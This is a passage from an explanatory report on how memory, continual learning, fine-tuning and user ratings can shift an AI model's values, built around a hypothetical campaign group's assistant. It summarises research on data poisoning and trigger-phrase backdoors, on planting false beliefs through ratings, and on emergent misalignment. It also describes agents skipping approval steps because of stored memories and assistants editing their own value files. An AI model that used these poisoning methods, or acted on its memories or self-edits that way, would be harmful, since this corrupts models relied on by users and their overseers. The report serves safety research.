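A memory program can record an assistant's own suggestions as the user's preferences. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant recommended audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user replied with a question about a passport, but the memory program recorded a preference for author-narrated audiobooks and added that the user had chosen one. When the user later wanted another audiobook, all four agents in the test followed this supposed preference without checking. Similarly, if an assistant already leaned towards the campaign group, its own suggestions could come back to it from memory labelled as the members' wishes.

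Saving a preference can also lose the context it applied to. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that an assistant with a file of notes kept up with changes in a user's preferences over time but could not tell two contexts apart. It filed a rule from one context under a general heading, then applied it in the other. Similarly, an assistant could save Monday's request about a speech as a general rule and apply it to briefings on Thursday.

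Retrieval favours some memories over others. Lam and colleagues discuss a formula that lets old entries fade:

$$w = e^{-(t/\eta)^{\kappa}}$$

Here *w* is an entry's weight, *t* is the time since the program last retrieved it, *η* sets how quickly entries fade, and *κ* sets the shape of the curve. If *η* is 30 days and *κ* is 1, an entry last retrieved yesterday has a weight of 0.97, and one last retrieved 90 days ago has a weight of 0.05. This is meant to clear out stale facts, but each retrieval resets *t* to zero. Notes on the group's favourite subjects would therefore keep a high weight, while a note about a critic's evidence would fade because nobody asks about it.

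The retrieved notes then affect what the assistant reads and says. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) compared six models with and without a remembered preference for news outlets with a particular political leaning. A preference for left-leaning outlets made the models include them more often, by 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5, 40 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 48 for GPT-6 Luna. The increase was statistically detectable for every combination of model and leaning except Opus with left-leaning outlets. The GPT models generally showed larger increases, partly because they cited fewer articles when they had no memory, which left more room for an increase.

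One line saved in memory led the model to read a source regularly. A group that wanted to be the assistant's main source wouldn't have to supply every document itself if the assistant searched for them. However, using a user's favourite newspaper is a normal part of personalising an assistant, and the measure doesn't show whether the model stopped reading other outlets.

Notes can also affect what the assistant leaves out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference for short answers led models to omit critical information. When the user had stated the preference, models gave no sign that anything was missing in 78% to 96% of these omissions. When the model had inferred the preference and written the note itself, the range was 75% to 94%. The preference also made models more likely to choose an option for the user without explaining the trade-off. Outsiders can also plant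 such preferences through material the assistant reads.

Finally, the new exchange enters the store. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) traces how an error in a stored lesson affects what an agent does next, which in turn affects the record it draws later lessons from. Deleting the original lesson doesn't by itself undo this, so a member who removed Monday's note would still have Thursday's.

### What repeated rewriting does to a memory

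Rewriting tends to make memories sound more certain. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed memories through repeated rounds of extraction and merging. Over the rounds, there were substantially more errors about when something happened and whether it was planned, uncertain or real. In one example, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was actively building it, and friends who were supportive in general became supporters of that project.

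Such errors matter a great deal when an answer depends on the memory. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised three models' failure rates by 84 to 93 percentage points on questions that needed the information. Removing the memory raised them by 93 to 99.5 points.

An assistant's memory can make it perform worse even when the source material is correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a small set of visual puzzles, all of which it solved without any memory. The model then built up a memory from the correct solutions to those puzzles, and with that memory in its context, it failed on 46% of them. Each rewrite of the memory could drop useful details or add false rules. A stream of near-identical examples also made the memory fit those examples too closely and work badly on others, which is a concern for an assistant that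 reads only one group's leaflets.

However, *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) put a different memory system through 20 rounds of consolidation, about ten times as many as it would normally use, and found no increase in invented content. The share of newly written entries with unsupported content fell from 26.6% to 24.7%. The system did lose some rare facts, with retention and answer quality both falling by about 12% to 13%. For a group's assistant, the rare facts might well be the ones that came from critics.

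The difference may depend partly on whether a system can recover what it has dropped. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of rewrites when each summary replaces the last, because a stored mistake also affects what the system retrieves for the next summary. If the system keeps the original text and can go back to it, errors should stay roughly flat. The stable system in the 20-round test could reverse its forgetting, which fits this prediction.

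New experience can also correct a memory. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent doing chores in a simulated household, where it failed to find an apple and a potato. After it later succeeded with the same kinds of object, its updated memory gave the effort of searching as the reason for the earlier failures. The agent had clear feedback because it either found the object or didn't. An assistant that writes an unfair briefing may get only a member's thanks, which wouldn't show that the briefing was unfair.

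A simple calculation shows when the loop would make a slant grow. Let *s* be the slant already in the memory store, *u* the slant that the source adds in each round, and *g* the fraction of the existing slant that comes out of one trip through the loop:

$$s' = g\,s + u$$

Suppose *u* is 0.05 on an arbitrary scale and the store starts neutral. If *g* is 0.9, the slant levels off at 0.5, as drift with an anchor did in the earlier calculation. If *g* is 1.1, the slant reaches 0.8 after ten rounds and 2.9 after twenty. Once the source stops supplying material, the slant halves every six or seven rounds if *g* is 0.9, but keeps growing if *g* is 1.1.

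Losing detail lowers *g* for a fact, because a half-remembered fact is less useful, but it may raise *g* for a preference. For example, "Prefers the group's figures for speeches" becomes a broader rule if "for speeches" is lost. So the flat rate of invention over 20 rounds is reassuring about made-up facts, but less so about preferences.

### When a private habit changes professional work

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memories affect decisions they have nothing to do with. An agent acts by calling tools, which means it sends commands with particular settings to other programs. In one scenario, a user who habitually skims novels asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue. The agent has to set data validation to "quick" or "comprehensive", and the user's reading habits are no reason to choose "quick".

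The researchers built 105 such scenarios in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each involved one of five traits: impatience, thrift, a love of simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. They ran every scenario with no memories, with five or six neutral ones, and with five or six that displayed the trait. They then counted how many of the critical settings had moved to a worse value than the agent chose without memories:

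$$r = \frac{\text{critical settings that got worse}}{\text{all critical settings}}, \qquad \text{tool-drift} = r_{\text{biased}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

Drift is the rate with biased memories minus the rate with neutral ones, which removes the effect of just having memories in the context. Across eight models, the rate was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased ones. The drift was at least 0.33 in every model and reached 0.78 in one. When Dabas and colleagues varied the mix, even a small share of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect. If this holds for a group's assistant, adding many harmless notes to the store wouldn't dilute the effect of a few slanted ones.

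These are worst-case figures. Another AI model had four attempts at each scenario to make the drift as large as possible, and the memories often shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. The benchmark doesn't measure how often such drift happens in ordinary use.

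The drift also persisted when the researchers passed the traits through three widely used memory programs, which often dropped the personal context and stored a general instruction. When that happened, the models could no longer tell that the preference was irrelevant. In ordinary conversation, the models could ask a question before acting, but most rarely did.

Dabas and colleagues examined the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to see why the memories had this effect. A biased memory moved the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way, so a description of the user seems to have functioned as an instruction to the model. Pushing the activations back restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases.

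This makes tool-drift a good example of shallow value drift. Until someone deletes the memories, an agent may skip an approval step it would otherwise have treated as necessary, even though nobody asked it to. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories helped only partly, reducing the rate at which it chose worse settings from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 for neutral memories. The researchers suspect that developers reward personalisation heavily in training and rarely penalise a model for applying a memory where it doesn't belong.

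### When facts about the user change the reasons

A memory can change what a model gives weight to even if its final answer still looks sensible. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 422 questions that involve a trade-off and have no single right answer. Three human annotators agreed that the answer to each shouldn't depend on who was asking. The researchers asked a model each question by itself, and again after a line about one of ten kinds of personal attribute, such as the user's age, occupation or disability.

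Another model labelled each step of the written reasoning with the value it appealed to. There were 11 labels under four headings: social, practical, protective (preventing harm) and personal (inner experience). A program then lined up the two sequences of labels and counted the mismatches. Suppose a model's reasoning about a workplace dispute is labelled protective, protective, practical. If a line about the user's disability changes this to personal, personal, practical, two of the three steps differ, and the drift score is 0.67.

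Any two runs of a model differ a little, so Fang and colleagues also tried replacing the personal facts with meaningless filler, such as extra punctuation. In the two models they used for this check, filler did not significantly change the reasoning, major events such as a bereavement changed it a lot, and the personal facts came in between. Measured against each model's normal variation, the effect of the personal facts was 0.77 to 0.90 standard deviations for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.75 to 0.98 for the small model Qwen3-4B. It was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B (0.35 to 0.49) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.37 to 0.49), but every kind of fact significantly affected all four models.

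The score measures how far the reasoning moved, not in which direction. It doesn't show that a model came to share its user's values, or that the new reasons were worse. Fang and colleagues treat the shifts as warning signs that need follow-up. They tested single questions, so the effect might not build up over months. Written reasoning may also differ from what goes on inside the model. Even so, the personal facts changed which considerations the models raised, though they contained no argument. A note that the user belongs to the campaign group might do the same before any member tries to persuade the assistant.

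Further training reduced the drift in three small models without removing it. The best result was for Gemma 2 2B, where the average score fell from 0.309 to 0.186.

### Memories that refuse to change

Assistants can also be too slow to revise a stored preference. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an article by an AI on a site that runs largely unattended, summarises a study of nine models and 27,720 test items. In each item, a user stated a preference and a later event implied that it had changed. Barlark gives the example of a user who mentions a new job or a new diagnosis. The models recognised the change in 2.2% to 13.3% of cases, while people did so in 93.3%. When the user stated the change outright, the models were almost always right.

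Giving the models more time to reason didn't solve the problem. Some worked out in writing what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely to act on it than models that hadn't.

Those figures are second-hand, but Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, found a milder version of the same weakness. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 users, whose preferences sometimes changed after an event they mentioned. All 25 models tested chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers, and the best model answered only 52.8% of the questions correctly. Showing two of the newest models only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence stating the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. The models' main difficulty was therefore working out what the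 event implied, rather than finding it in a long history.

This stickiness favours whatever the application saved first, whether fair or slanted, so it would protect an assistant only in some circumstances. If an early note recorded that a member wanted both sides of every argument, months of one-sided conversation might not displace it. But the group could override that note by stating a new preference, since models readily accept those. And if the first note recorded that members trust only the group's figures, the assistant might keep relying on those figures even after a newspaper showed that the treasurer had made them up.

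It is also not a fixed trait of a model. According to Barlark, accuracy rose by 52 points when the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation. But the models then made the opposite mistake, overriding preferences that users had stated explicitly.

There is some evidence that trained behaviour, as opposed to an early note, persists despite what is in the memory store. *Why Bother Me Again?* found that supplying the right preference did not override an assistant's habits in how it writes its replies. In tool-drift, an irrelevant note did change what agents did. These findings need not conflict, because the first study tested preferences the assistant should have followed and the second tested preferences it should have ignored. Models got both wrong. A trained habit might persist despite a direct request and still change in response to a stray detail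 about the user, so resistance in one test is weak evidence of resistance in the other.

### Flattery, and files about the assistant itself

The loop could also encourage flattery, because an application that learns what pleases its users gives a flattering model more information to use. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 well-known findings on 20 models. Newer models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenged them, but their tendency to praise whatever the user prefers had become stronger. These tests did not involve a memory store. With one, the assistant would know each member's preferences before the conversation began, and could praise a draft speech more warmly because a note recorded that its author admired the leader.

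Besides notes about the user, such as "prefers the group's figures", some agents keep a file describing their own character, with entries such as "I am loyal to the group". They load this file in every session and can edit it. Dabas and colleagues found that descriptions of a user can act like instructions. Descriptions of the assistant probably have at least as much effect, though their experiments didn't test this.

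A theoretical paper, *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026), explains why some edits to such a file matter more than others. Changing a single rule can damage one skill, but changing the part of a system that revises its rules can damage its ability to notice or correct later changes. For the group's assistant, adding "keep speeches short" would change a single rule, while deleting "consult an outside source before changing this file" would change how it revises its rules.

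The paper also asks which standard approves a change of standards. If the old standard permits the change, then in one sense it still supports the result. But the assistant may judge the next edit only by the new standard. It might amend "be fair to everyone" to "be fair to everyone, but don't dwell on critics", and later to "be fair to members". Each change could be acceptable under the version just before it, even though the last version might not have been acceptable under the first. The paper suggests testing a modification on an isolated copy before adopting it, but adds that the test's value depends on the criterion for judging the result. If that criterion comes from the assistant's latest version of the file, every step could pass.

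## What happens when one user's material changes the model's weights?

If an assistant trains on a user's slanted material, the slant may appear in answers about subjects the material didn't cover. Users can't remove it by deleting a line, as they could with a slanted note in the assistant's memory.

The nightly training that Dennis and colleagues built for software developers shows how one user's material could change a model's weights. They call its three steps reflection (extracting points from the day's transcripts), synthesis (inventing dialogues about those points), and training. The extracted points are the user's stable preferences, lessons from mistakes, and facts about the project.

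Each invented dialogue shows an assistant acting on one of these points. In one, the user wants only the requested changes made to a program, so the assistant fixes one line and mentions another problem without fixing it. The wording varies because earlier research found that a model trained on a single phrasing of a fact could memorise it and still fail to produce it when the question was worded differently.

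The training step runs through about 18,000 such dialogues eight times. This took 1.5 hours on a data-centre chip and 8.2 hours on a consumer graphics card. The table shows how many test questions the model answered correctly.

| | Untrained, no context | Trained, no context | Untrained, full conversation in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's preferences | 31.8% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Lessons from mistakes | 9.1% | 74.6% | 93.0% |
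| Project facts | 7.7% | 78.2% | 89.3% |

The model scored 18 points lower on lessons and 11 points lower on project facts after training than with the full conversation in view, but no lower on preferences. If that pattern holds outside software, overnight training would preserve a slant that works like a preference better than the facts that might correct it.

When Dennis and colleagues added more conversations, they started again from the original model and trained a new adapter on everything extracted so far. Restarting this way is a partial anchor, like the one that made drift level off in the earlier calculation. It is only partial because the adapted assistant's answers become part of the next day's transcripts. The researchers warn that biases in those transcripts could end up in the weights. They did not measure whether the training affected the model's refusals or other safety behaviour.

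### Why a narrow lesson can spread

A model uses the same weights for every subject, so a lesson about housing can change its answers about something else. Let L be the model's error on the training material, and let M be an unrelated tendency, such as how strongly it favours a callous answer over a kind one. Each has a gradient (written ∇), a list of how much it would change if each weight changed slightly. A small training step of size η moves the weights so as to reduce L, and M changes by roughly:

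$$\Delta M \approx -\eta \, (\nabla M \cdot \nabla L)$$

If the product of the two gradients is zero, learning the material doesn't change M, to first order. The tendency grows if the weight changes that reduce the error also raise M, even though the training material contains nothing about it.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity. The misalignment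 on unrelated tasks largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

This contrast suggests that the model learned something about the kind of author who would write such code. Nadaf tested that idea on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process the same text twice, once after being told that the speaker was reckless and once after being told that the speaker was careful, and recorded the difference in its activations. The difference was much the same across four unrelated topics. Blocking this direction in the activations throughout a fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a character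 that the model could already play.

However, blocking the reckless character also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. This model also didn't reproduce the original contrast: between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after the security-course version. Nadaf also found that in the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers only slightly harder than the course version did, and ordinary chat pushed it harder than either. So the shared weights explain how a lesson can spread, but we can't predict how far it will spread from how bad the training material is alone.

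The breadth of the training data seems to matter too. When Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad training data among four subjects, the broad misalignment grew. A campaign group's publications also apply one outlook to many subjects, though a political outlook may not spread in the same way.

### Character traits inside the model

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed tracking such changes with what they called persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activations when it shows the trait with those when it doesn't. They can then check whether training has moved the model along that direction, or push its activations the other way.

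*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a similar technique to study honesty, which is closer to a value than most of what these studies measure. After Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned on risky financial material, its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed its activations along an honesty direction taken from the original model. This raised the honesty score to between 75% and 79%, higher than before the fine-tuning, but more than a fifth of the model's answers were still misaligned. The fine-tuned model could evidently still represent honesty, even though it answered less honestly.

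Most research on emergent misalignment measures harmful behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They used 3,202 test items and left out any on the subject of the training. Because some behaviours were common to begin with, they scored each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

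$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{rate after} - \text{rate before}}{1 - \text{rate before}}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The two newest models shifted least, but the Qwen result may be misleading because the adapter reached only part of its unusual architecture. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score. Training on the same questions with good answers had almost no effect, so the content of the answers caused most of the damage.

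Domingues and colleagues also found that models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in different ways. Researchers still disagree about the broad cause. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before the training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly, which fits the idea that training builds on what is already in the model.

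None of this would help the campaign group much, because the group wants an assistant that shares its outlook and would be embarrassed by one that recommends electrocution.

### Losing old values without gaining new ones

Fine-tuning can also wear away a model's trained values without replacing them. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that even a few passes over completely harmless data can erase a model's refusals.

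Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, harmful requests succeeded 36.7% of the time with Qwen2.5 7B, 44.2% with Llama 3.1 8B and 16.6% with Qwen3 4B. In a separate experiment, the Qwen2.5 and Llama models had started at 2.1% and 3.2%.

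Some training examples did far more damage than others. Bach and colleagues ranked examples by the size of their gradients, which shows how strongly each one would change the weights. The largest gradients came mostly from questions with very short expected answers, where the model would normally have written much more. The researchers trained copies of each model on either 3,000 examples with large gradients or 3,000 with medium-sized ones. They compared each copy's predictions with those of the pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, and of the aligned model, which had also learned to refuse. A smaller distance in the table means more similar predictions.

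| Model and examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, large gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, middling gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, large gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middling gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained habits and further from their alignment training. One proposed explanation is that a model learns its pretrained habits from far more text than it later learns refusal from, so the habits return when something disturbs the model. The evidence for this is modest. The gradients of the damaging examples pointed somewhat more towards the pretrained weights, but only in the final layer, and the correlations were between 0.18 and 0.41.

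A group that curates a source wants the assistant to move towards the group's own values, and this kind of decay doesn't do that by itself. An assistant that has lost its refusals might help a member write a vicious letter to a critic, but it would also help the critic write one back. Decay could still help the group by weakening commitments that would have made the shift in values harder.

An experimenter can separate the two by training one copy of a model on a source's material and another on its opponents' material. If *a* and *b* are the changes in the two copies on the same measure, then:

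$$\text{shared change} = \frac{a + b}{2}, \qquad \text{directed change} = \frac{a - b}{2}$$

The shared change captures anything that training does to both copies, including decay. The directed change measures how far each copy moved towards its own source.

### Ordinary material that takes one side

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, ran this kind of experiment with material much closer to a campaign group's leaflets. They wrote 200 economics questions, such as what makes a good tax base, and had a Claude model answer each one twice, once from a left-leaning school of economics and once from a right-leaning one. The answers were dry and factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning answers,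 then asked both copies about ten unrelated areas, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Another model rated each response from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing).

They also asked leading questions to try to draw out extreme views of both kinds, and rated how extreme the answers were from 0 to 1. The last two columns of the table come from applying the formulas above to their results.

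| Measure | Change after left-leaning training | Change after right-leaning training | Shared change | Directed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political lean in unrelated areas | +0.168 | −0.186 | −0.009 | 0.177 |
| Extreme right-wing content | +0.08 | +0.19 | +0.135 | 0.055 |
| Extreme left-wing content | +0.26 | +0.20 | +0.23 | 0.03 |

Each copy's political lean moved towards its source's side on subjects its training had never covered, and almost all of the change in lean was in that direction. But both copies became more willing to produce both left-wing and right-wing extreme content. A third copy, trained on balanced answers, was as extreme on the right-wing questions as the right-leaning copy. Most of the increase in extreme content therefore looks like a loss of restraint rather than the adoption of an ideology.

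Smaller, more practical datasets also shifted the model's values. Fifty answers about workplace matters such as pay and pronouns, written from a diversity-focused viewpoint, moved the model left by 0.152. Fifty pieces of sales advice for food supplements, all backed by research but selectively worded, made the model less protective of users. When users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as giving up insulin, its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

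Graham and colleagues also trained on real text from think tanks, the closest match to a campaign group's own publications. They used 147 questions and answers from conservative and free-market organisations and 92 from progressive ones. The model's average lean was 0.58 before training. The conservative and free-market set moved it by −0.07, and the progressive set moved it by +0.11. This is weaker evidence of a broad shift, because some of the test topics overlapped with the progressive material and each set had only one training run, but it does show that the effect doesn't depend on AI-written text.

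Fine-tuning on the material had a broader effect than putting a little of it in the context. When the researchers showed the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics, it shifted nearly as far as the fine-tuned copies on economics but much less in other areas. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because five examples are far fewer than the 200 used for fine-tuning.

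### How far these results reach

The size of the effect varies with the model and the training mix. The same economics training moved Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, by only +0.09 and −0.04. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary assistant conversations roughly halved the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 and removed most of the rightward one. That mixture would be hard to maintain in the campaign group's office, where nearly every conversation comes from members.

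Some of the shift may also be shallow. On questions such as which way to turn at a fork in a path, the right-leaning copies chose options like "right" and "clockwise" 54% to 55% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and 39% to 42% for the left-leaning copies. These choices don't reflect anyone's values, so training had apparently strengthened associations with the words "left" and "right" as well as with the politics.

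In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning models on one political topic changed their stances on others, and traced this partly to neurons that many topics share. But *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning significantly changed political test scores in a study that included politically neutral data for comparison. A change in score is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted the views in its training data, unless training on opposing data moves the score the other way.

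Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, reports a result that fails that test. Terry trained one copy of a Qwen model to name teams from America's coasts as its favourites and another to name teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both changed their political answers considerably, but in much the same way and with no clear liberal or conservative lean, so in terms of the formulas almost all of the change was shared. Asked to explain one of its answers on abortion, the coastal copy replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests that the models may have become less coherent, or may have learned to state opinions where they used to decline.

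A model trained on conversations could pick up views from the user or from the assistant. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned models on real chats between users and GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and tracked their stances on 11 topics. The stances changed very early in training. On immigration, the share of neutral answers from a small Llama model rose by 38 percentage points, most of it in the first tenth of training. The researchers think this happened because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers, and the model learned the assistant's habits rather than the users' opinions. The model started out pretrained but with no assistant training, so an assistant with established values might change less.

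A campaign group's raw transcripts might therefore do little to change an assistant that had answered the group's members fairly. The pipeline that Dennis and colleagues built could remove this protection, because it generates new replies in which the assistant does what the user prefers. If members prefer briefings that leave out critics, the training data would contain dozens of examples of an assistant leaving them out.

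No published study seems to have tested one-sided material in a nightly pipeline of this kind. Graham and colleagues trained their models once, on deliberately slanted answers, and measured what the models said. They did not test whether a right-leaning copy would summarise a left-wing critic unfairly, or how deeply it held its new views. Their results make it plausible that a year of leaflets could shift an assistant's opinions on subjects well beyond those in the leaflets. It is still unknown whether the assistant would also treat the group's opponents worse.

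Screening the material would be difficult. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a developer can check a whole dataset before an ordinary fine-tuning run, while an assistant that learns continually may receive the same material one piece at a time. Graham and colleagues' datasets passed moderation even though OpenAI could check them whole.

### When a model simplifies its own values

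A model might also change its values by reasoning about them, through the value systematization mentioned earlier, in which one simpler value absorbs several others. The forum post's main example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which gives them clear answers where the intuitions conflict.

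According to the post, capable agents will probably question their goals, because working out how to achieve something often involves asking whether an intermediate goal is worth pursuing. They could extend this habit to higher goals when their values conflict, when nobody has settled what people want, or when their picture of the world changes. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, concluded that being the same person over time consists only of psychological continuity. He then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's.

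Almost every week, the campaign group's assistant would face a conflict between its duties to be fair to critics and useful to members. Even if no leaflet argued against fairness, the assistant might decide that fairness had only ever mattered as a way of serving people, and that the people it serves are the members. An assistant without memory would lose that conclusion when the chat closed, but a continual learner could save it, train on it overnight and, if copies shared what they learned, pass it on to other branches.

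There are good reasons to doubt this account. The post acknowledges that several researchers disagree with it about what would trigger systematization. An agent can question an intermediate goal without questioning its highest ones, and developers may succeed in building agents that don't question their instructions. The post also allows that deeply trained values might survive any amount of reflection. Its case rests largely on comparisons with philosophers, who want their values to form a system, whereas most people live with conflicting values and settle each case as it comes.

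Even if systematization did happen, the group could not count on it to favor loyalty. An assistant that had to choose between fairness and loyalty every week might just as easily settle on fairness and start adding the critics' case to every briefing.

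## Can one user or a small group shift a model that learns from everyone?

A group supplies all of the training data when it trains its own copy of an assistant, but very little when its conversations go into a shared model. Suppose 3,000 members of the campaign group each rate ten answers in a month when the developer collects 300 million ratings. The group has contributed one rating in 10,000, which seems too small a share to have a noticeable effect.

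*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists three common reasons for treating user feedback as low-risk. One user or a small group supposedly can't shift a model that learns from everyone, feedback supposedly changes a model's tone rather than its knowledge, and users can rate answers but not write them.

The dilution argument works if training resembles taking an average of opinions on each question. But training adds up many small changes to the weights, and most ratings have nothing to do with any particular question. Let M be a tendency, such as how often the model dismisses the group's critics. By the same approximation as in the last section, one pass through the ratings changes it by:

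$$\Delta M \approx -\eta \Big( \sum_{\text{group}} \nabla M \cdot \nabla L_i \; + \sum_{\text{everyone else}} \nabla M \cdot \nabla L_j \Big)$$

If millions of other people have rated answers about the same critics, and prefer fair ones, the second sum is much larger than the first. If they have instead rated answers about recipes and spreadsheet formulas, each term in the second sum is close to zero, and the sum may stay small however many ratings there are. So a small group should have little influence over whether a shared model values honesty in general, but perhaps a lot over how it describes a local dispute that nobody else asks about.

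### One user's ratings

Hillel and colleagues tested the dilution argument mainly on Zephyr 7B, a small open model. They simulated a user who could only ask questions and rate the answers, mixed that user's ratings with ordinary feedback from a public dataset, and trained the model on both. The simulated user tried to plant a belief in an invented animal called a wag, false financial news, and a habit of writing code with a security flaw. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between a good answer and a planted one.

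| Target | Planted examples | Planted answer chosen before training | Planted answer chosen after training | Planted content in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 in 2,000 | 5% | 51% to 65% | Mostly absent |
| False financial news | 200 in 2,000 | 34% | 81% | Mostly absent |
| False financial news | 100 added to 10,000 clean ones | 34% | 73% | Not reported |
| Insecure code | 200 in 2,000 | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

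The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would have noticed nothing.

With two options, a model that guessed would choose the planted answer half the time, so a result of 51% could mean that the model had lost its old view without gaining a new one. The 73% and 81% are harder to explain that way. But the invented facts rarely appeared when the model answered in its own words, and they reached 16% of open-ended answers only when half of 10,000 training examples were planted. The researchers also repeated the animal test with DPO, another common way of training on preferences, and report 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers. These effects are far weaker, although the researchers call them comparable, and a developer's choice of training method may matter a great deal.

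The insecure code appeared in most open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it was easier to teach because the model already knew both ways of writing the code and the ratings only had to make it favor the insecure one, whereas believing in the animal meant overriding what it knew. Changing an assistant's values may be more like teaching the insecure code than teaching belief in the animal. An assistant can already write both a fair and an unfair summary of a critic's argument, and ratings could teach it which to prefer, though nobody seems to have tested this.

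Even in the most diluted test, about 1% of the examples were planted, which is a hundred times the campaign group's share of the ratings in the opening example. But the group's 30,000 ratings far outnumber the 100 planted examples that worked. Whether the group has any influence therefore depends on whether it is the number of planted examples that matters or their share of the total.

### The number of planted examples or their share

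In one kind of attack, the number of planted documents clearly matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. They added documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

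Fine-tuning gave the same result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of planted examples this took changed little when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The formula above suggests that adding ordinary text doesn't weaken the planted habit because ordinary text never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model what should follow it. The habit did slowly weaken, though, when Souly and colleagues continued training a model on clean text alone. They didn't test whether it would survive the safety training that developers do before release. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which planted behaviour survived later training, but Souly and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive.

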